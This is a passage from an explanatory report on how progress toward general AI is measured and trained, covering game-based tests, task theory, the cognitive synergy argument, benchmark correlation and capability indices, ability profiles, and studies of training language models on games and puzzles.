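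Lance Ying, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues revived the approach for current AI systems. In 2025 they proposed testing how quickly a machine can work out the rules of games whose structure is new to it. Their much broader AI GameStore project, described earlier in this report, followed in 2026. For a first trial, a language model and human helpers adapted 100 games from the Apple App Store and Steam charts. The best of seven AI models that could process images scored less than 10% of the human average on most of the games. Developers have released stronger models since that trial, which dates from February 2026.

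The sample favours people by design, because games become popular only if people can learn them and enjoy doing so. The low scores are good evidence that those models could not learn popular games as people do. They are weaker evidence about generality in Legg and Hutter's sense, which also covers environments that no person would enjoy or even understand.

### Why sampling needs a theory of tasks

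Sampling from programs or games gives a researcher many tasks but no account of how they differ. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, compare this with aircraft design. An engineer designing a plane to carry 300 passengers across the Atlantic in eight hours can vary the wind speed or runway length in a simulation, and knows from physics what each change means. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what changes when they replace one task with another.

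Their argument starts from the usual rule that a fair comparison gives both systems the same task in the same environment. This works for two similar systems, but no single set of tasks can suit every AI system and distinguish between every pair. Even if researchers agreed on one, it would become outdated, and developers would build systems that specialize in it. Researchers will therefore have to compare systems that did different tasks, which requires knowing how the tasks relate to each other.

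A task theory would let researchers compare tasks, break them into parts, estimate the time and energy they require, and build variants with known differences. *FraMoTEC* describes an early software tool for this purpose. In one example, a system must drive a car along a straight track and cross a finish line quickly without running out of fuel. If the goal is instead to stop between two points, the race becomes a parking task. The car and track are the same, so the tasks would look nearly identical to a researcher who counted shared components. But parking requires slowing down at the right moment, so a controller that could only accelerate could finish the race but not park.

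Thórisson and colleagues also suggest placing tasks on a common scale by dividing the number of successful action sequences by the number of possible ones. This ratio is the chance that a performer acting at random will succeed. If one task has a ratio of 1/10 and another has a ratio of 1/20, doing both in succession has a ratio of 1/200, provided that how someone completes the first does not affect the second.

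This ratio alone can't show how hard a task is to learn. For a 20-row grid in Deep Sea, the exploration task described earlier, the ratio is about one in a million, the same as for a password of 20 binary digits. But an agent in Deep Sea can see after each move whether it moved right, so an agent that remembers this and explores systematically needs at most 21 attempts. A wrong guess at the password rules out only that one password, so guessing it takes about 500,000 attempts on average.

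Thórisson and colleagues therefore want a theory of tasks to describe several properties, including what the performer can observe and how long feedback takes to arrive. These properties would distinguish Deep Sea from the password. Predicting how much each one affects a particular system would also require a theory of how that system learns, which they deliberately kept separate.

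## Whether scores on separate abilities add up to progress

Even with a good collection of tests, it is unclear what a partial score means. A machine that passes half the tests may be halfway to general intelligence, or it may have only the abilities that are easy to build separately. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014) considered it relatively straightforward to test for human-level AGI once it exists, for instance by seeing whether a robot can graduate from university, but described measures of partial progress as "more controversial and problematic".

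### The cognitive synergy argument

Three years earlier, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, had suggested an explanation. They reasoned as follows:

1. With limited computing resources, human-level intelligence depends on several components that help one another. They call this cognitive synergy.
2. A system that lacks a few of the components is therefore severely impaired, and may do little better than one that lacks most of them.
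3. For any given task, a much simpler program built for that task alone can beat the incomplete general system.
4. On any intermediate test, narrow programs will therefore do better than systems that are partway to general intelligence.

In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), Goertzel defined synergy more precisely as a relationship between processes that can help each other when they get stuck. For example, a program that proves theorems may have too many possible next steps to try them all. A memory of similar proofs could suggest which to try first, but could not check the result by itself.

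To illustrate the second premise, Goertzel and Wigmore imagine a system with ten critical components. The system is dramatically impaired with only eight of them and can hardly do anything with six or seven. They do not think anyone has a list of such components, but they expect real systems to behave roughly like this.

Suppose a system has ten components and its performance is the product of their quality. If every component works at 50%, the system performs at 0.1% (0.5¹⁰). Raising them all to 80% brings performance only to 11%, and raising them from 80% to 100% adds the other 89 points. Someone who averaged the component scores when they were all at 80% would report 80% for a system performing at 11%.

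The third premise is a much stronger claim than the first two. Goertzel and Wigmore support it by suggesting that a component is harder to build, or has to be more complicated, if it must cooperate with many others. They found this while working on OpenCog, an AI system designed around synergy. But experience with one design is weak support for a claim about every task and every general system.

Goertzel and Wigmore give four examples of intermediate tests. In one, suggested by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. The others are answering questions about a story, passing the elementary school reading curriculum, and learning to play an arbitrary video game. Some researchers thought each test required most of what makes up general intelligence, while others expected a narrow program to pass. They thought the only way to find out was for many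 people to try hard for a long time.

They concluded that a project can lack impressive intermediate results without being on the wrong path. This may be true, but the same reasoning would also excuse a project that was on the wrong path. They acknowledged that they had proved nothing and said they would welcome a good way to measure partial progress.

In the comments below the essay, Goertzel conceded that a wide collection of unannounced tasks might work as a test if systems had to learn them on the spot. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very poorly until they reached a critical level of completeness. Their abilities would then jump and, after that, improve steadily.

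Language models have not followed this pattern. They became useful while still lacking many human abilities, and they have improved in fairly small steps. They also overtook specialized programs at many language tasks, which contradicts the third premise, that narrow programs can win at every task. Narrow programs do still win at some, such as the Rovers planning problems, on which Scorpion Maidu beat every language model mentioned earlier.

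Someone who accepts the argument could reply that language models still lack a critical component, such as the ability to keep learning for years, and that the jump will come when someone adds it. Gradual gains on existing tests cannot rule this out. The argument may also apply mainly to systems that engineers assemble from separately built parts. Training a single large network can improve everything in it at once, so there may never be a stage when eight components are finished and two are missing.

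### When scores rise together

The opposite view, which comes from research on people, is that abilities tend to improve together, so a few tests can stand for many. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, g, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes these correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities someone has. Krakauer found similar positive correlations in the scores of 39 language models on 14 benchmarks.

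An invented example with five systems and three tests shows what such a pattern can hide.

| System | Knowledge | Maths | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise together perfectly, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls as the other rises. To calculate the correlation between knowledge and maths, we multiply each system's distances from the mean of 50 on the two tests, then add up the products to get 700. Dividing by 1,000, the largest total possible with this much variation, gives a correlation of 0.7. The other two pairs of tests have the same correlation.

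Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation. In this example all three tests get equal weight, so the first component ranks the systems by their average score. It accounts for (1 + 2 × 0.7)/3 = 80% of the variation. The remaining 20% comes from the different strengths of A, B and C.

If we had tested only A, B and C, the correlation between any two tests would have been −0.5. The positive correlations arise because D and E are better at everything. A correlation therefore depends on which systems are tested as well as on the tests. A component that accounts for 80% of the variation need not correspond to any single ability inside the systems.

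### Five Atari games instead of 57

Researchers who develop game-playing agents often report a median score over 57 Atari games, which takes a great deal of computing. In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) looked for a few games that would predict this median. They collected published results for 62 algorithms and tried every eligible set of five games, about four million sets. For each set, they fitted a weighted sum of the logarithms of the five scores to the median.

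The best set was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert. In the table, R² is the share of the variation between algorithms that the prediction accounts for. The last row is a set that the DQN algorithm's developers used in an early paper.

| Games used | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting 3 of the 5 | 0.976 | 14% |
| The 5 games of Atari-5 | 0.984 | 10% |
| Those 5 and 5 more | 0.992 | 7% |
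| 7 games from the DQN paper | 0.756 | 39% |

Three well-chosen games predict the median far better than the seven from the DQN paper, so the choice of games matters more than their number. But Aitchison and colleagues picked the best of four million sets using data from only 62 algorithms, so some of the fit is probably luck. They checked each set by repeatedly leaving out some of the algorithms, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

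They then tried Atari-5 on four algorithms from a later paper. The estimates were 13% to 26% too low, perhaps because that paper used different game settings. Comparisons between the algorithms were more accurate, with an average error of about 7% relative to the best of the four. But Atari-5 ranked two of the algorithms in the wrong order, estimating medians of 96 and 95 when the true medians were 109 and 129.

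A good prediction of the median can still miss important abilities. Atari-5 poorly predicts scores on games that require a lot of exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge. An algorithm could improve greatly on one of these games and hardly change its median, so Aitchison and colleagues recommend testing them separately. In Skiing, scores tended to fall as scores in several other games rose. The game gives no points until the end, and agents easily learn to race to the finish and ignore the penalties for missed flags.

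No choice of games can avoid this problem entirely. If two algorithms are equally good at the five games but one is better at a sixth, their Atari-5 scores will be identical.

### Predicting what language models can do

The same approach works well for language models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trains in much the same way. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together accounted for about 97%.

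Within a family, the first component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Families differed in how much ability they got from a given amount. Ruan and colleagues then predicted performance on a new task from the three components:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α.

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's scores on the components, and the experimenter fits the other numbers to the results of weaker models. As x rises from −4 to 4 in steps of 2, the success rate goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The curve is smooth, but a researcher who tested only two models, one at 2% and one at 88%, could easily think the ability had appeared suddenly.

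Other researchers had reported such jumps on tasks like unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. Ruan and colleagues found that the curve, fitted to weaker models' results, predicted how stronger models would do on these tasks. It also predicted GPT-4's scores on tests that require a model to act over many steps, using only results from models weaker than GPT-3.5. Their predictions for future models, published in May 2024, held up for newer ones such as Llama 3.1 405B.

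This is good evidence that partial scores on simple tests can measure language models' progress towards harder tasks. It also counts against Goertzel's predicted jump, but only for abilities that a larger model of the same general kind turned out to have. If an ability requires a new kind of component, a curve fitted to models without that component would not show it.

The components are harder to interpret than to use. Ruan and colleagues describe the first as general capability, the second as reasoning and the third as programming. But as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains, their method equates a model's capabilities with its first three components, so these names are interpretations of patterns in the scores. Analyses of other models and tests have produced different results. Ruan and colleagues mention one in which a single factor accounted for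 85% of the variation, and another in which three factors together accounted for 82%.

### Epoch AI's capabilities index

The research group Epoch AI uses the tendency of scores to rise together to place language models on one scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four of them. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and a model with capability C should score about

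1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. Models with capabilities of 140, 150 and 160 should score about 12%, 50% and 88%. Models at 180 and 190 should both score above 99%, so this benchmark barely separates them. A harder benchmark can separate them, and the scores of models that have taken both show how much harder it is. Old and new models can therefore appear on one scale even if they have taken no benchmark in common.

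The scale is arbitrary, with Epoch AI setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, to 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, to 150. In its latest analysis, which covers models up to early August 2026, Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while the best score among models without reasoning had risen by 6. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Several other models had intervals that overlapped with this one, including Claude Opus 5, which was released in July and scored 161.6.

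A straight line on this scale does not mean that other measures improve at a constant rate. When the index began, about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. If that still held, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of its intervals. This makes it hard to say that one model's gain in capability is twice as large as another's, but it doesn't change most of the rankings.

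There is fairly strong evidence that different benchmarks rank models similarly. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks using the models tested on both. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. But some comparisons included models from 2019 to 2025. As Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task, like systems A and E in the invented example. The correlations might be much lower for models released in the same month.

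### When the correlation may break

Knowing why scores rise together would show when they might stop. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

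The second principal component of Epoch AI's benchmark data offers a little evidence for a contingent world. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed. The second gave high scores to models that were good at office and computer tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all from Anthropic's Claude series, hence its name, "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this apparently did not make its models exceptional at maths, as one would expect in a contingent world. However, the component was only slightly larger than those in random data of the same size.

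Later results support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares a model's score in each subject with the score predicted from its general score. Claude models had done better than predicted in software engineering across most generations, and worse in maths. The maths gap may be closing, since it was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. We can't tell from this alone whether Anthropic put more work into maths or its models' general ability carried over. A more direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on coding, maths or neither, and see which other scores rise.

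In a contingent world, the correlation could fail for any system whose developers had different priorities. Even in a deep world, it could fail for a different kind of system. From the invented table, we would predict that a system scoring 70 in coding would score about 50 + 0.7 × 20 = 64 in knowledge. But if that system is a program that searches for short pieces of code and cannot read a sentence, its knowledge score will be close to zero. The five systems in the table give us no information about such programs. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may score low on its index despite being very capable in their own field.

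Goertzel raised the same objection in 2011. People who are good at verbal analogies tend to have many other useful abilities, but the programs that solved such analogies reasonably well at the time had none of those other abilities. A test that indicates broad ability in people may therefore not indicate it in machines.

Training on a test can also break the correlation. If developers raise system A's coding score from 50 to 90 by training it on similar problems, its average rises from 40 to 53, although its knowledge and maths scores stay the same. An index based on many benchmarks reduces this effect only if developers target a few of them. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, optimize for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models. The index may therefore make the gap between open-weight models and the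 best closed ones look smaller than it is.

### The 2012 roadmap and AGI Preschool

Researchers can report a profile of separate abilities instead of relying on a single number. An early plan for doing this came from a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) lists 14 areas of competence, such as memory, planning, social interaction and building things, and seven scenarios for testing them.

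One scenario was a preschool for a robot or a simulated agent, which Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj had developed in 2009 as AGI Preschool. The preschool would have a table of blocks, a circle of chairs for conversation, an area for ball games, and a place for acting out roles. Young children at play combine seeing, moving, talking and solving problems, and psychologists already have many tests for them. The aim was to reproduce the variety of a preschool without requiring the agent to behave exactly like a child.

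Some of the proposed tasks are small controlled experiments. In one, an agent learns to build a block structure such as a pyramid, and should learn faster with spoken instructions than without them. In another, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is in the room, then moves it to a blue box after Sam leaves. The agent must say where Sam thinks the ball is. An agent that reports only where the ball really is will be wrong.

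Adams and colleagues recognized that developers could write a separate program for each task and add a switch to choose between them. They therefore preferred broad families of tasks to specific tasks, and included many that require learning. They suggested that a system that did well in 25% of the areas, across several scenarios, could claim interesting progress. Doing well in 50% would be very substantial progress, and 90% would put the system close to artificial general intelligence. They presented this as a rough judgment, because the areas have no agreed weights. Two systems could each reach 50% by mastering seven of the 14 areas, with no area in common.

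Goertzel co-wrote the roadmap, although by the synergy argument a system with 80% of its components can do very little. The two are compatible because the roadmap measures what a system can do, while the synergy argument is about how much of it has been built. If both are right, a project might build most of its system's components before the system did well in even a quarter of the areas. The roadmap's percentages would then describe the system's abilities fairly but be a poor guide to how much work was left.

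### Ability profiles since 2025

*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) combines scores on ten broad abilities into a single percentage, with each ability weighted at 10%. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of human mental abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

Adding the scores lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for long-term memory would score 90%, but it could not learn a new job over several months. Multiplying the scores, as in the synergy example, would give the same system zero, which is too low because it could still do much useful work within a single session. The ten separate scores are more informative than their sum or product.

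*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier efforts, including this one, did not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. Its framework, from Google DeepMind, has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

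Researchers would test a system on a wide range of held-out tasks for each faculty. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The results would form a profile showing what percentage of these adults the system outperforms in each faculty. The profile doesn't need a total score. Burnell and colleagues think that a system that falls behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence.

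Well under half of people would meet this standard, although Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the human median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. A person who is excellent in nine faculties and slightly below the median in the tenth would fail. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 (0.5¹⁰) would be above the median in all ten. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is higher than that.

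Burnell and colleagues published the framework with profiles of only imaginary systems, because many of the tests did not exist yet. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Tools also make testing difficult, because a history test no longer measures a system's memory if the system can look up events on the internet, but banning lookups means the test no longer describes the system that people use.

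The names of the faculties come from research on people and may not fit machines. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for reasoning and for knowledge ranked language models in much the same order, so two bars on a profile could largely reflect the same ability. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues avoided part of this problem in 2025 by starting from what each question demands. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as attention, reasoning and specialist knowledge, with levels from 0 to 5 or more. A language model assigns each question a level on every scale, and a system's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

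Suppose a system can handle level 4 on a scale of reasoning but only level 2 on a scale of chemistry knowledge. It will probably fail a chemistry question that requires simple reasoning and level 3 knowledge. Its average score on a science benchmark would not reveal this weakness. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on 63 tasks and found that the scales helped predict success on individual questions, including questions from unfamiliar benchmarks.

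The levels do not change when new models take the test, unlike the difficulties in Epoch AI's index, so they could also describe tasks for a very different kind of system. It is uncertain whether they would predict that system's results equally well, since all 15 systems tested were language models.

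## Toy environments as training grounds

The tests described so far measure existing systems, but researchers also use toy environments to build more capable systems by letting them practise there. For a test, we need evidence that the score reflects an ability, whereas for training we need evidence that practice improves what the system does elsewhere. A task may therefore be useful practice even if it is a poor test, as scales are for a pianist.

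### Graded environments and XLand

An agent that learns from rewards learns nothing from a task at which it never succeeds. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with four possible actions of which one is right, and the agent gets a reward only if it gets all ten steps right. An agent acting at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576). If it can practise the first step alone, then the first two, and so on, remembering what worked, it needs about four attempts at each stage and about 40 for the whole task.

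The argument for graded environments, which start easy and get harder, holds only if each stage teaches something needed for the next. Someone also has to arrange the stages, which is difficult when the goal is general ability and nobody knows what the stages are.

DeepMind tried to automate the grading of tasks by difficulty in XLand, a simulated 3D world presented in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). A program generated the terrain, placed simple objects on it and combined basic relations into goals, such as holding a purple ball or standing near a yellow pyramid. If one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's is to stay out of sight, they are playing hide and seek. The final agents practised on about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. The training process picked tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent, and each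 new generation of agents began by imitating the best agent of the previous one.

The developers wanted agents that were competent at many tasks and never failed completely. They looked at percentiles of the scores because an average can hide complete failures. Suppose one agent gets full marks on eight of ten tasks and zero on the other two, while another gets 70% on all ten. The first has the higher average, 80%, but at the 10th percentile it scores 0% and the second scores 70%.

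The final agents failed completely on only a small percentage of held-out tasks, which people could not do either. In 2023 another DeepMind team added hidden rules to XLand, such as two objects turning into a third when they touched, and gave the agent several attempts at each task. The agent remembered its earlier attempts and got better at new tasks within minutes, about as fast as people did.

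The XLand agents began as untrained networks, so their abilities came from practice in XLand. But the held-out tasks were also in XLand, and neither project showed that this practice would make the agents better at anything outside it. DeepMind's later agent for 3D games, SIMA 2 (2025), is built on Gemini, a language model already trained on a large amount of text.

### Ngo's argument about environments

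In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a reason to doubt that most environments would produce general intelligence. Training changes a neural network in small steps, each in a direction that improves its score. Even if a general system would get the best score, training can reach it only if the small steps along the way also improve the score. In chess, learning to recognize a few more positions improves the score immediately, while the beginnings of a general ability to reason may not improve it at all.

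Ngo called the view that many environments offer a route to general intelligence the easy paths hypothesis, and the view that few do the hard paths hypothesis. Ngo took the hard paths hypothesis seriously because work on chess, Go and StarCraft had produced systems that could each play only one game. Training on many tasks might not solve the problem, since no collection of tasks is nearly as varied as what a general system should handle.

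Evolution did produce general intelligence in an environment that nobody designed, but Ngo argued that this is weak evidence about how common such environments are. Even if only one in a million led to general intelligence, everyone able to ask the question would have come from one that did.

Ngo also proposed a thought experiment in which another species gets as many neurons as people have, without any added weight or energy use, and its brain then evolves for 100 million years while its body stays the same. Ngo expected most species to get better at their own way of life without ever discovering scientific laws, perhaps because they live alone or cannot handle tools. Nobody can run this experiment, so the prediction is a guess, and Ngo acknowledged that even here our own history may bias the examples we think of.

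One critic objected that a lack of environments was not holding research back. The critic argued that no one had failed at Go because they lacked a simulator, and that agents still struggled with Atari games that had been available for years. Ngo replied that the question was whether different environments would bring general intelligence closer, and that progress on the existing ones could not answer it.

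Another, more serious objection was that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had picked up many human concepts just by predicting text. Language may have taken a long time to evolve because speaking is of little use until someone understands, but a language model learns from language that already exists. On this view, text was already a good enough environment, and the learning system needed to improve. Ngo accepted the point about language but thought that gains from text prediction might level off before models could reason.

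Later developments partly support both positions. Language models now reason, and they learned most of what they know from text, which seems to have been a much easier path than chess or XLand. But much of their improvement at reasoning since 2024 came from practising by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which are another kind of environment. A toy environment can therefore be useful by adding to what a model has learned from text, and no longer has to produce general ability from nothing.

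### From small games to other reasoning

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play both sides of noughts and crosses, a bargaining game and a three-card form of poker, with a reward only for the final result. Because the opponent improves along with the player, the difficulty adjusts automatically. The researchers then tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The table shows average scores.

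| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation every time, but the last two models, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions or to reason, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Llama started with the lowest score, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain its small gain.

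Liu and colleagues think the games teach habits of reasoning. In the poker game, a player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet should fold, because folding loses one chip and calling loses two. Working this out means going through the cases one by one, a habit that is also useful in mathematics. When the researchers used a language model to classify game records and maths solutions from late in training, 72% of the records and 71% of the solutions showed this habit. The similar percentages are weak evidence of transfer, because many maths problems call for separate cases anyway.

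The size of the gain is also uncertain. *Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reran SPIRAL's official code on Qwen3-4B-Base. Its figures give an average gain of 4.4 points over the same eight benchmarks, compared with the original 10.5. About half of the gain came from one benchmark, and the score on another fell from 50% to 45%. Feng and colleagues were presenting a rival method, not making a dedicated attempt at replication. Their own method, which also rewards abstract reasoning during play, averaged 43.3, slightly less than Liu and colleagues had reported for plain self-play, so differences in set-up can evidently matter as much as the method.

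In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, on two games. One was a two-player version of Snake. In the other, the model had to say whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. Its average score rose from 47.7% to 50.6% on maths problems with pictures, and from 54.9% to 81.7% on arithmetic questions about scenes of 3D blocks.

In a control condition, extra training in the same format barely changed the model's scores without the true rewards. When the researchers marked random moves in Snake as correct, the model averaged 49.4% on maths, geometry and block scenes, compared with 49.1% before training and 62.3% with the true rewards.

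Xie and colleagues also report that training on games beat training on maths problems. On the maths benchmarks, the game-trained model led the best maths-trained model by only half a point. In geometry it led the same model by 28.7 points, but mostly because of one benchmark, where the maths-trained model scored 3.8% and the model it was built from scored 45.6%. A drop that large looks more like answers in the wrong format than a loss of geometry skill. Another maths-trained model came within a point of the game-trained one in geometry.

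In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison. They trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B by the same method on 100 game tasks, 100 maths problems or 100 programming problems, then tested them on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, the collection of problem generators mentioned earlier. The original model solved 56.0%, the model trained on programming 59.0%, the one trained on maths 62.3% and the one trained on games 63.5%.

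The 95% interval for the game model's lead over the maths model is 0.4 to 2.0 points. This accounts for the choice of test problems but not for luck in training. The comparison uses only one trained model of each kind, so a second run might reverse the order. The maths model also practised the same 100 problems repeatedly, while the games kept supplying new situations. Game training made no clear difference to competition mathematics (78.6% before, 78.4% after) or to repairing real software. The improvement carried over to other short puzzles, including many that were not games, but there is no good evidence that it went further.

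More games seem to help a little. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 new games. A second model programmed each game independently from its description, and the researchers rejected any game for which the two versions disagreed about who won. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on games that a larger model had played against itself, which raised its average over 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. The same amount of material from the three SPIRAL games raised it to 60.6, and the larger model's reasoning on non-game problems raised it to 60.8. About 15 of the 17 points therefore did not depend on the new games, or on games at all, and probably came from learning how the larger model reasons. Self-play afterwards added another 2.4 points.

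The content of the practice can matter more than its amount. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), training on artificial logic problems that used only if–then rules raised scores on ordinary benchmarks by 0.5 points, while training on problems of the same depth in a richer logic, with statements about "all" and "some", raised them by 8.1. Even so, models did no better than chance on logic problems about three times as deep as those they had practised on. *When Domains Interact* (2026), however, finds that puzzles and logic are largely domain-specific and need practice of their own.

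### New ability or existing ability

Training on poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 34.0 to 43.4, nearly as much as training on all three SPIRAL games. The poker game has three cards and two players, so only six deals are possible. A model can hardly learn much mathematics from such a game, so the practice may mainly have drawn out abilities that the model already had from earlier training.

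One result from Xie and colleagues fits this explanation well. They trained a version of their model on Snake described only in words, and its score on the block scenes still rose from 54.9% to 80.1%. Because this training included no pictures, the model must already have recognized blocks well enough and become better at using that visual information.

In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026), models trained on generated text improved at questions that require combining several facts, even though the text shared no facts with the tests. This rules out memorized facts as the explanation, but the models may already have been able to combine facts before this training.

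A common way to look for new ability is to give the untrained model many attempts. Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to study models trained on 48,000 maths problems. Most often, Pass@1 rose while Pass@1024 fell. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its Pass@1 is 10% and its Pass@1024 is almost 100%. If training makes it solve the first problem every time and the second never, both figures become 50%. The model is now more reliable but solves fewer kinds of problem.

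The opposite also happened on BoxNet, a Reasoning Gym task that the untrained Qwen model rarely solved. Training raised Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues show that such gains can occur without new ability. If training makes a rare method ten times as common, raising the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to 64%.

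They also compared the methods the models used. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in any of the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. But a method that the untrained model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶), so many of these methods may not have been new.

The same caution applies to *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), which reports one of the largest gains from puzzles. Training a 7-billion-parameter model only on constraint puzzles raised its Pass@32 (the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts) on a set of very hard maths problems from 16% to 36%. Thirty-two attempts are too few to show whether the model was unable to solve the additional problems before the puzzle training or just solved them rarely.

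Drawing out an ability is still worthwhile, because a method that works once in 10,000 attempts is of little use to anyone who can't recognize the right answer. But the gain is limited by the abilities the model already has, and other training may draw out the same abilities first. That would explain why SPIRAL did so little for models that had already learned to reason.

### Worlds larger than the agent

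A toy environment can also leave out a problem that a general system has to solve. In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, which says that for many problems the world is far larger than the agent. As *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) explains, such an agent may not have the capacity to learn the best fixed solution, so it should keep adapting an approximate one to its current experience.

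Suppose an agent can store only one number, its prediction of whether the lamp in its room is on (1) or off (0). The agent alternates between two rooms, one with the lamp on and one with it off, and spends 100 steps in each before switching. The best fixed prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 at every step. An agent that always predicts what it last saw is wrong once every 100 steps, for an average squared error of 0.01. If the agent can recognize the rooms and store a number for each, it can learn both and then stop learning. An experimenter who tested only this larger agent would conclude that agents don't need to keep learning.

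The games in SPIRAL are tiny compared with the models that play them. A noughts-and-crosses board has at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, while the models have billions of parameters. Such small games don't force a model to retain some information and discard the rest.

This objection applies to worlds that an agent can exhaust, and not every simplified world is one. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) criticize existing environments for continual learning because they change in unnatural ways and do not reproduce the relation between a small agent and a big world. But they want better simulators, partly because these let researchers test algorithms quickly on a small scale. An experimenter could also limit the agent instead of enlarging the world. *The World Is Bigger!* argues against imposing such limits from outside and suggests making the agent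 part of the simulated environment, so that the environment is always larger than the agent.

Self-play can also use a larger world. In *SPICE* (2025), a model writes its own questions from a large collection of documents and tries to answer them. This worked better than self-play without documents, as the big world hypothesis predicts. But the documents also supply facts and reliable answers, so the improvement may not be due to the size of the world.

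### Evidence of a real step

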